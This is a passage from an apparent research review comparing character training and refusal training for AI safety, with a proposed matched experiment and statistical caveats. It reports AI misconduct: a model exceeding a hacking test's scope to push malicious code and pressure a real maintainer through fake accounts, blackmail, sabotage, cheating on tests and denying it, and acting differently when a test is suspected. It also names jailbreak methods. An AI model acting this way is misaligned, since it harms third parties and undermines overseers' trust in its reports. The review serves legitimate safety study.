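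Part of the drop might be due to the classifier, which was trained on chat answers and not on emails. In another experiment, the models had no tools or agent instructions and were asked only to draft the email. Most of the drop disappeared, so working as an agent seems to have suppressed the personas more than writing an email did.

Some of this loss of style may be good judgment, since someone who asks an assistant to email their landlord probably doesn't want the message in verse. More importantly, none of these scores measures safety. The saboteur would earn a perfect F1 by hiding bad advice in every setting, and a kind model could score near chance by writing plain, honest emails. Nobody checked whether the email agents did anything harmful. For safety researchers, the test shows at most that a trait learned in chat may appear only faintly in a new format, which is a reason to test conduct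 there too.

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) reviews several measures that depend less on recognising a voice, including PersonaGym, which automatically scores how well a model keeps to an assigned persona in varied environments. It also describes Lu and colleagues' "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's activations that tracks how far the model remains in its default assistant persona. Movement along this axis predicted drift away from the persona and sometimes coincided with undesirable behaviour. Researchers could apply such a measure to both emails and chats. They would still need to check behaviour separately, because the internal signal of harmfulness described earlier barely changed in models that had stopped refusing.

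### Stated values

Maiya and colleagues avoided measuring a model's values by simply asking about them, because earlier studies had found only a weak correlation between how chat models described their own personality and how people perceived the models. One of those studies also found that giving a model a persona in its prompt changed its self-description more than its behaviour.

They instead measured what they call revealed preferences. They instructed the model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without revealing its choice. GLM 4.5 Air then judged from the answer which trait the model had chosen. From 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits, they gave each trait an Elo score, the rating system used in chess, in which a trait gains more points for beating a highly rated one.

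The trait rankings of the three models had an average correlation of 0.44 before character training and 0.87 after training with the loving constitution, so three quite different models ended up with similar preferences. The training also suppressed opposing traits that the constitution never mentioned. This is good evidence that the training affected more than the listed traits, but it doesn't show consistency across contexts, because every choice took place in the same kind of chat and the traits describe manner more than morals.

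Training a model on one set of values can also shift others. *Side Effects of Character Training* evaluated a group of character-trained models against one another's constitutions as well as their own. Most had adopted the intended values, but their scores on the other constitutions had also changed. A consistency test that covers only the trained values would miss these changes.

Kutasov and colleagues found in interviews that a model trained on documents about Claude's constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained after they added conversations showing good answers, and it was present even in Claude Opus 4.5. They take the gap as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude persona. A simpler reading is that the documents taught the model facts about someone called Claude, which it only partly applied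 to itself.

Interviews with the models were still informative about their conduct. Across a set of experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often in a separate test. But some models had trained on more documents than others, and the extra training could have improved each of these scores independently. A correlation across models also can't show whether a particular model will act on its stated values during a difficult task.

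### Conduct in settings unlike the training

The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 described earlier measured conduct directly, by tempting an AI agent to misbehave. Training on near copies of the test situations worked well only when the answers showed good reasons. Training on a much smaller set of examples of ethical advice to users worked just as well.

On that test alone, the two kinds of training look equally good and differ only in cost. But in a broader automated audit, whose scenarios were much less like the near copies, Sonnet 4 misbehaved least after training on the advice. According to Kutasov and colleagues, training on near copies can even be risky, because it hides the symptom the test was meant to detect while leaving most of the problem in place. They cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on near copies, which almost never committed blackmail but misbehaved far more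 often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Those two models differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

A low rate of bad behaviour in one context is hard to interpret without knowing how close that context was to what the model was trained on. A study of consistency should therefore include contexts at several distances from the training data, and the developer should set some of them aside before training begins.

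Training on the advice worked only when the answers were very good. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude reread each conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. The rate of bad behaviour was 22% in the untrained model, 19% after training on data prepared without this step, and about 1% after training on data prepared with it. Both versions of the data covered the same dilemmas, so the variety of situations can't explain the difference. Broad coverage seems to need good reasoning as well.

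Training on documents also improved behavior in new settings. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on text about the constitution and fiction about AIs that behave well, then on generic conversations. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described someone handling a difficult conversation calmly. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, a large improvement for material so unlike the test. Still, a model that commits blackmail in nearly a fifth of such cases is far from safe. The rate was still falling as the researchers increased the collection to 350 million tokens.

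The stories were motivated partly by the finding, mentioned earlier, that Sonnet 4 behaved better as Claude than under other names. The researchers had changed only the AI's name in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. The model often behaved badly even as Claude. They think safety training had attached good conduct to the Claude character, so the model fell back on its pretraining when it had another name. Stories about admirable AIs in general should improve that fallback behavior. To test this directly, researchers could repeat the name comparison on a model trained with the stories and check whether the gap had narrowed.

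This is a practical weakness for anyone deploying a model, because companies often give an assistant their own brand name. If newer models still behave this way, doing so would put the assistant in the less safe condition. Changing the name is also one of the few contextual changes an experimenter can make while keeping the rest of the scenario fixed.

Small changes to the training format also helped in unfamiliar settings. Kutasov and colleagues took RL environments in which users made harmful requests in chat and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions, without changing the requests. The tools were of no use for the requests, and the model was still talking to a human, but its behavior in the agent tests improved somewhat faster than with the plain versions. The email personas had no such training, and it would be interesting to test whether it would have preserved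 more of their style.

The researchers also checked whether the benefits of documents lasted through later training. They prepared four versions of a smaller model:

- one with generic SFT only;
- one with constitutional documents followed by the same SFT;
- one with the documents followed by high-quality SFT on harmlessness;
- one with the documents followed by high-quality SFT on questions about the model's own values.

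All four then went through RL in environments that reward harmless behaviour. The generic version improved during this stage, but the versions trained on documents kept their advantage, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of training reinforce each other. This is evidence that the advantage persists through further training, but the test was an easy one because the RL pushed in the same direction as the documents. It doesn't show whether the advantage would survive unrelated or opposing RL.

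Good conduct in these scenarios doesn't guarantee good conduct in others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data or coached whistleblowers while acting as agents. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reports no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models working as coding assistants. These findings can both be true because they come from different scenarios.

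### A model that acted against its own judgment

Claude Mythos 5 is the clearest recent case of a model whose conduct did not match its stated values. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested its hacking ability by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

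In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation without internet access. When a task grows too long for a model to process at once, a summary replaces its earlier work. Starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, they added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

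With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition stopped most attacks, while facts from which the model could infer that it shouldn't attack stopped none. This weakens the hope that good judgment will fill the gaps between rules, at least for this model on this task.

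A simple number can express the gap. Let s be the share of answers in which a model calls an action harmful, and a the share of runs in which it takes that action from the same starting point. If the model never did what it judged harmful, s and a could not add up to more than 1. The excess,

gap = s + a − 1

is therefore a minimum estimate of how often judgment and conduct conflict. A model that calls an attack harmful 80% of the time and attacks 70% of the time has a gap of at least 50 percentage points. With the 16 additions, Mythos 5 always attacked, so its gap was equal to s.

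Six of the seven models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between what models said and what they did in just three models, all versions of Claude. Because the result depends on the question, anyone comparing two models on this measure has to fix the questions in advance.

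One explanation is that safety training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it without details of how Anthropic trained the model. In their records of the models' reasoning, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. This suggests that models often don't consider the harm during a task, although a direct question makes them consider it. Interviews would then measure how well a model judges harm once somebody else has raised the issue.

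When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was a real person, it often dismissed the possibility with poor arguments. In one run it noted that a real user was active in a discussion on the software site GitHub, but added that "this is presumably staged". It also took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every instance they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models used these arguments less, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause. The pattern resembles the motivated reasoning that Khursheed and colleagues produced by rewarding harmful answers, but here nobody had set out to create it.

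The case is weak evidence about character training in particular. Anthropic teaches its models a constitution, but it also uses refusal training and much other training, and no version of Mythos 5 without the character training is available for comparison. The case is much stronger evidence against using interviews to measure durability. Models' reports about their own past conduct have a similar weakness. UK AISI found that every model it checked for cheating on capability tests had tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably admit this when asked.

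### Awareness of being tested

Consistency also includes behaving the same way whether or not anyone is testing. This is hard to measure because a model may detect the test. A model that infers its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid in the real world, which makes it look worse than it is, but one that infers researchers are checking its ethics may behave unusually well.

Järviniemi and colleagues addressed both problems with a larger test, using 100 simulated hacking challenges and eight models. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four were at 1% or below. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays of the original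 incident, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

The newer Claude models look much better behaved. But Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models raised it far more often. To see how much this could matter, let q be the share of runs in which a model suspects such a test, and let b₁ and b₀ be its rates of bad behaviour with and without the suspicion. The measured rate is

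measured rate = q b₁ + (1 − q) b₀

Suppose a model attacks 60% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, the measured attack rate is about 59%. If it suspects one in 90% of runs, the measured rate is 6%, even though its behaviour outside tests hasn't changed. These figures are invented, but they show why the researchers did not attribute the improvement in newer Claude models to better alignment.

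Looking only at runs in which the model states no suspicion helps a little, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly an alignment test 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted the idea, so the true rate of suspicion during the task could be anywhere between 2% and 45%, or outside that range.

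GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet, though the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. Such runs still matter, because a model that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real could misbehave on real systems that it mistakes for a simulation. In four earlier incidents reviewed by Anthropic, the test instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to real systems. When Mythos 5 was wrong about whether the consequences were real, its mistake tended to be the one that let it continue.

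A model can also score zero because it lacked the opportunity to attack. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 delivered an attack in the 100 challenges. GPT-5.5's reasoning mainly listed practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly declined on the grounds that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if the task were easier or its skills improved.

Character training could worsen the problem of test awareness, because its documents and conversations contain many ethical dilemmas and a model trained on them might become quicker to recognise one as a test. The experiments on Sonnet 4 partly guard against this. Its pretraining ended before the blackmail scenario became public, so it could not have remembered the published version, though it could still have found the situation suspicious. A study that attributes better conduct to character should report how often each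 model suspected a test, and should include some scenarios that look like ordinary work.

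## Comparing refusal and character training on matched models

Suppose testers need ten times as many attempts to jailbreak one company's character-trained model as another company's rule-trained model. Character training might be the reason, but the models will also differ in size, pretraining data and amount of safety training. One may also have stronger filters screening its requests and answers. Outsiders can't measure most of these differences, and they can't remove them without the weights.

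Even models with the same data, size and safety training can have different weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied 150 models with one billion parameters. They pretrained three base models on each of 25 datasets, changing only the random seed between the three. They then made two finished models from each base model, using the same safety training with the examples in a different order, and tested each finished model 20 times on each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Two models built on the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98. For separate runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.81, only slightly above the 0.78 for runs on different data.

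The models also differed in how often they failed overall. Pretraining data accounted for about 49% of that variation, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the post-training examples for 19%, though all three estimates are imprecise. Every model had the same kind of safety training, so that could not account for any of the variation.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by training its own matched pair of models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compared refusal training with a method that OpenAI calls safe completion, in which the reward is an answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety. The two models had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and about equally safe answers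 to openly malicious ones. Two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, showed similar patterns, but they differed in too many ways to show which change was responsible. The study doesn't cover character training or durability, but it shows that a large developer can run this kind of comparison.

### Character added to a model that already refuses

Open experiments avoid the differences between companies by starting from one released model, but that model has usually already had refusal training, which confounds the comparison. Maiya and colleagues, Le and colleagues, and Singh added their training to chat models. Khursheed and colleagues started from gpt-oss-20b, which gave no harmful answers to their plainly worded test requests even before character training. These experiments therefore compare refusal training alone with refusal training plus character training.

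In an invented example, researchers fine-tune four models on the same 100 harmful examples and then measure how often each gives safe answers.

| | Neither | Refusal only | Character only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 5% | 40% | 60% | 62% |
| Case 2 | 5% | 40% | 10% | 62% |

An experiment that tests only "refusal only" and "both" gets the same results, 40% and 62%, in either case. In case 1, character training holds up better than refusal training and could replace it. In case 2, character training does almost nothing by itself and only helps a model that can already refuse. A developer deciding whether to drop refusal training needs to know which case applies, and most published experiments can't distinguish the two.

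### Extra training and how to match it

A model that receives both kinds of training also trains for longer, and the extra training could itself explain some of its durability. The evidence is mixed. A constitution without a rule against harm delayed harmful RL about as long as the full versions did, but Singh's random rewards gave no protection.

Baines and colleagues trained one model on documents about the trading clerk's charter and a control model on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. They then fine-tuned both on examples that covered five of the charter's seven clauses. Both models learned those five fully, so without the control, the effect of the examples would have been attributed to the documents. The other two clauses appeared only in the documents. The charter model based on GLM-4.5-Air followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for its control. With a 27-billion-parameter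 Gemma, the figures were 37% and 26%.

"The same amount of training" can mean the same number of examples or the same number of tokens, among other things. Suppose a typical refusal has 20 tokens and a typical self-reflection has 500. With 10,000 examples each, one model trains on 200,000 tokens of refusals and the other on 5 million tokens of reflections. Equalising the tokens would take 25 times as many refusals, which might teach the model to refuse everything. It is better to use longer refusals that include an explanation, and to make up any remaining difference in tokens with ordinary conversations.

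Training on equal numbers of tokens doesn't guarantee equal influence, either. In Baines and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 100,000 tokens of conflicting examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. Each kind of training should therefore be tested in several amounts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared models trained to speak as the mathematician Ada Lovelace with models that had become broadly misaligned. The two groups had the same base models, training settings and number of examples, which was 4,000 in one comparison and 7,049 in the other. In both comparisons, the misaligned models defended their claims more often when challenged, so the amount of training did not explain the difference.

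The amount of training needed also varies between models. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used a constitution to teach models to avoid large gambles with money and computing power. Their Qwen models improved early and then levelled off, while the Gemma models barely changed over the first few million tokens and then improved sharply. If they had stopped training before this improvement, they would have concluded that character training doesn't work on Gemma.

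### The teacher and the form of the data

Character training can look better than refusal training just because its data is better written. In Maiya and colleagues' recipe, a model many times larger than the student wrote the character answers, while a one-sentence refusal takes little skill to write. Kutasov and colleagues found that rewriting answers to fit the constitution better, with the same dilemmas, made a very large difference to behaviour.

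Dhoot and colleagues removed this difference by using a frozen copy of the student as the teacher, with the constitution in its instructions. For a comparison, the same copy could write the refusals, with a policy on forbidden requests in its instructions instead. The teacher's own safety training also matters, because a teacher that refuses readily will put refusals into the character data. For this reason, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, chose a lightly safety-trained model to rewrite their training answers.

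The two kinds of data should also go through the same training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught three models to refuse using ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that included reasoning about safety, and ORPO. The method changed how the models computed refusals, and training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of computation in all three models. Character data usually contains reasons and refusal data often doesn't, so researchers could easily credit character with an effect that training on any reasoned answers would have.

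The two training sets also need to be equally varied. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) tried to compare fine-tuning on answers with fine-tuning on refusals. The answers included 1,000 different texts, while one refusal set had 154 and another repeated a single text. The paper reports the comparison as unresolved, partly because a model that refuses indiscriminately passes all of the paper's safety tests. It recommends writing a different refusal for every prompt.

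### Starting behaviour and attacks aimed at refusals

Models can start out different even when their training is carefully matched, and these differences can affect their safety scores. Jagadeesh and colleagues gave their beneficial-trait model and its baseline equal computation, but the beneficial-trait model refused 2.7% of everyday requests and the baseline 1.5%. It also scored 76% on GPQA, a hard science test, compared with 72% for the baseline. In Singh's experiments, by contrast, moral training lowered accuracy on simple moral judgments.

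The choice of attacks can favour one kind of training. Removing the refusal direction, forcing an answer to start with "Sure", and collecting compliant answers to harmful requests are attacks that researchers developed against refusal-trained models. A character-trained model might withstand them and still fail if the attacker gave it a new persona, argued with it, or removed a direction that represents its values. A fair test has to include attacks designed for each kind of training.

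Researchers also need to adjust those attacks to each model. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 jailbreak templates on every model they trained. The same template ranked first on both models in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data, compared with 67% of pairs that differed only in their post-training seed. A researcher who finds the strongest attack on one refusal-trained model and uses it on all the others will therefore often underestimate how vulnerable those others are.

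### A design with four arms

A fair experiment could start with one pretrained checkpoint that has had no safety training. The researchers would give it a short round of SFT on harmless instructions so that it can hold a conversation, then make a copy for each of five experimental arms. Each arm would receive two blocks of training data of equal size.

| Arm | Block A | Block B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Ordinary chat | Ordinary chat |
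| Refusal | Refusals | Ordinary chat |
| Character | Ordinary chat | Character training |
| Both | Refusals | Character training |
| Neutral-content control | Refusals | Same process as character training, but with a constitution that contains no values |

The "neither" arm provides the floor for calculating retention, and it can go through the same later training as the other arms if the floor needs to account for that training. Comparing "character" with "refusal" tests the main claim. Comparing "both" with the neutral-content control shows whether the constitution's values matter or any constitution would have the same effect. The control includes refusals because a model with no safe behaviour to lose could not show whether extra training makes safe behaviour last.

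All five arms would use the same teacher, training objective, number of updates and number of answer tokens. If character training includes synthetic documents, the other arms need documents on neutral subjects. The documents and answers should be mixed together, because order can matter a lot. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave two models the same safety text and web text in opposite orders near the end of pretraining. On one set of harmful requests, later training reduced refusals by 2.6 percentage points when the safety text had come last and by 12.7 points when it had come first.

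Equalising starting safety is harder, because equal amounts of training may produce unequal refusal rates. The researchers could train several versions of each arm, replacing different amounts of its safety data with ordinary chat to keep the total number of tokens the same. They would then choose one version from each arm so that the two have the same refusal rate on harmful requests and the same refusal rate on harmless ones. They should check the match on a second set of prompts, because the versions may match on the first by luck. If no versions match, they can plot budget to failure against starting safety for each arm and compare the arms over the range of starting safety that both plots cover.

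The researchers would then test every trained model under harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning, opposing RL, jailbreaks and unfamiliar settings. For each kind of attack, they would run an equally large search for the most effective attack settings against each model. They would publish each arm's full curve across amounts of training, because both Vennemeyer and colleagues and Khursheed and colleagues found differences at one amount that were small or absent at another. They would report over-refusal and capability alongside each curve.

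The experiment needs several training seeds for each arm, and ideally a repeat on a second pretraining run, because Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining run strongly influences a model's weaknesses. Pretraining a separate model for each arm would cost far more. *Alignment Pretraining* reports training four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor, so five arms with three seeds each would take about 300,000 hours. The paper also reports that adding the text only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, so copying a late checkpoint for each arm is a reasonable way to save money.

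### What would support each side

Before seeing the results, the researchers should decide how large a difference would matter. They might say that character training lasts longer if its budget to failure is at least twice that of refusal training, with a confidence interval that excludes equal budgets. The advantage would have to appear across seeds and survive attacks designed to defeat character training. To support the claim that values are responsible, the "both" condition would also have to outlast the neutral-content control.

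If "character" and "refusal" failed after similar amounts of pressure, with an interval narrow enough to rule out a twofold difference, that would be good evidence against the claim. A wide interval would leave the question open. If the neutral-content control lasted as long as "both", extra training or practice at keeping up a persona would explain the durability of "both" better than good values would. If "both" did well and "character" did badly, as in case 2, developers would have a reason to use character training but not to drop refusal training.

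To test whether all of a model's good conduct depends on one persona, the researchers would also need to plot a separate curve for each behaviour. These curves would show whether honesty, caution and refusals fail together in the character-trained models but not in the refusal-trained ones.

The results could also differ by type of pressure. Character training might do better than refusal training in unfamiliar settings but no better under harmful fine-tuning. An average over all the tests would then depend mainly on how many of each type the researchers included.

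### Does matching remove what makes character distinctive?

Defenders of character training could object that this design removes its advantages. Character training is supposed to cover many subjects, give reasons and avoid needless refusals. If researchers give both arms the same prompts, the same amount of reasoning and the same over-refusal rate, they may be comparing two forms of refusal training.

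The design partly answers this objection by equalising the amount of training while letting the content differ. The character block can still include essays, stories and advice on hundreds of subjects, because the experiment is meant to test that breadth. Supporters of character training don't claim that it works because of a larger teacher or longer training, so the experiment can remove those differences without weakening their case.

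The objection is stronger for starting behaviour. If character training makes a model refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, choosing versions with equal rates hides a real benefit. The study should therefore report two comparisons. In the first, each method gets the same budget and its developers use the best recipe they can find. A company could use this result to choose between the methods. In the second, the models also start with equal refusal and over-refusal rates, which tests whether character lasts longer for reasons other than a better start. If character training won only the first comparison, its advantage would come from its starting behaviour and not from resistance to change.

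Additional arms could separate the effects of character training's components. One could train on refusals that explain their reasons, and another on refusals spread across essays, stories and conversations. If reasoned refusals lasted as long as a full character, developers would learn that the reasons accounted for most of the durability. Supporters of refusal training also have an interest in these arms, because beating a model trained on one-sentence apologies would show little about the best refusal training available.

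### The closest existing studies

No published experiment appears to include all four arms, but several contain important parts of the design.

Jagadeesh and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of values from the effect of extra training. They could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty by running their harmful fine-tuning on the two control models they have already trained, one using equal compute and one rewarded for general helpfulness.

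Lu and colleagues came closest to equalising starting safety. They made six copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model and trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics, safety text or writing about values and how AI should behave. All six then went through the same SFT, which included refusals. Afterwards, the copies trained on web text and on safety text scored within about one point of each other on refusals, capability and following instructions.

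Further DPO training on ordinary preferences unrelated to safety reduced refusals by 32 points in the copy trained on web text and by 24 points in the copy trained on safety text. The gap was consistent across three seeds. RL training on arithmetic reduced refusals by 17 points in the web-text copy and by 6 points in the safety-text copy, although both learned the arithmetic equally well. Models that behave alike at the start can therefore differ in how well their refusals last.

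The kind of text mattered, in a way that counts against character training. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe drafts and criticism of those drafts. The text about values, which included OpenAI's Model Spec and discussions of alignment, gave almost no consistent protection. This is only indirect evidence, since nobody had trained that copy to act on the values described in the text. The copy trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The safety copy's extra refusals may therefore reflect general caution more than better judgment.

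The effect also depended on how much training had come before. The same 500 million tokens gave about 9 points of protection when they equalled 1% of earlier training, 3 points at 0.1%, and half a point at about 0.01%. A result from a small, partly trained model may therefore disappear in a fully trained one unless the developer uses more tokens.

Del Pinal and colleagues avoided the problem of earlier refusal training by starting with a base version of Mistral-7B and fine-tuning it to follow instructions without safety training. They then trained copies of it on 1,000 examples each, half about safety and half about ordinary help. The safety answers followed one of four constitutions, based on consequences, duties, virtues or obedience to humans. The prompts and the model that rewrote the answers were the same for all four. The trained models became safer on a general test even when all the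 safety examples concerned harassment, or all concerned illegal acts. The study had no arm trained on plain refusals and didn't measure whether the improvement lasted. Adding that arm and then fine-tuning all the models on harmful data would be a fairly inexpensive first version of the four-arm experiment.

Dhoot and colleagues made the most direct comparison between training a broad character and training on narrow examples, though they tested attitudes to risk rather than refusal. Their character-trained models never saw the test's format, while other models trained on worked answers in that format. When the test's format changed, the best character-trained Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on examples. On Gemma, the models trained on examples did as well or better. A four-arm study using one family of models could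 therefore easily reach a conclusion that doesn't hold for another.

### How much evidence is in 1,200 answers

Differences between trained models can look more certain than they are. In the persona study, 84 of the original Qwen's 1,200 answers (7.0%) were critically misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice, compared with about 53 (4.4%) for the humorous persona. If every answer were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

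√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is 1,200. This gives 0.95 percentage points. The difference of 2.6 points is about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large less than 1% of the time.

The answers were not independent, however. They came from three fine-tuned copies of each model, which answered eight questions 50 times each, making 24 groups of 50. Answers within a group tend to resemble one another, because some questions invite bad answers more than others. If the correlation between two answers in the same group is ρ and each group has m answers, the variance grows by a factor of

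1 + (m − 1)ρ

The study doesn't report ρ. If ρ is 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so the 1,200 answers carry about as much information as 350 independent ones. The standard error rises to about 1.8 points, and the difference falls to about 1.5 standard errors. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. If ρ were 0.01, the difference would still be 2.2 standard errors. Because the result depends on ρ, researchers should estimate it from their own data.

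Both models answered the same questions, so researchers can measure the difference between them somewhat more precisely by comparing their results question by question. If the group effects in the two models had a correlation of 0.5, the difference would be about 1.8 standard errors.

None of these calculations includes variation between training runs. Suppose that repeating the whole process with new seeds makes the rate on each dataset vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run for each of the three datasets, and without the gain from comparing question by question, the difference falls to about 1.1 standard errors. Even with unlimited questions and answers, it would be only 1.6 standard errors with three runs per model.

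All eleven personas had lower rates than the original Qwen, but the eleven comparisons weren't independent. They all used the same three fine-tuned copies of the original model, so if those copies had unusually high rates by chance, every persona would have looked better. The humorous persona also had the lowest rate of the eleven, and the best of many results is usually partly due to luck.

If the standard deviation between runs were 2 points, an experiment would need about ten runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. Each run would have to repeat the character training as well as the attack. Khursheed and colleagues repeated their opposing RL but trained only one model on each constitution, so their repeats don't measure how much the character training varies.
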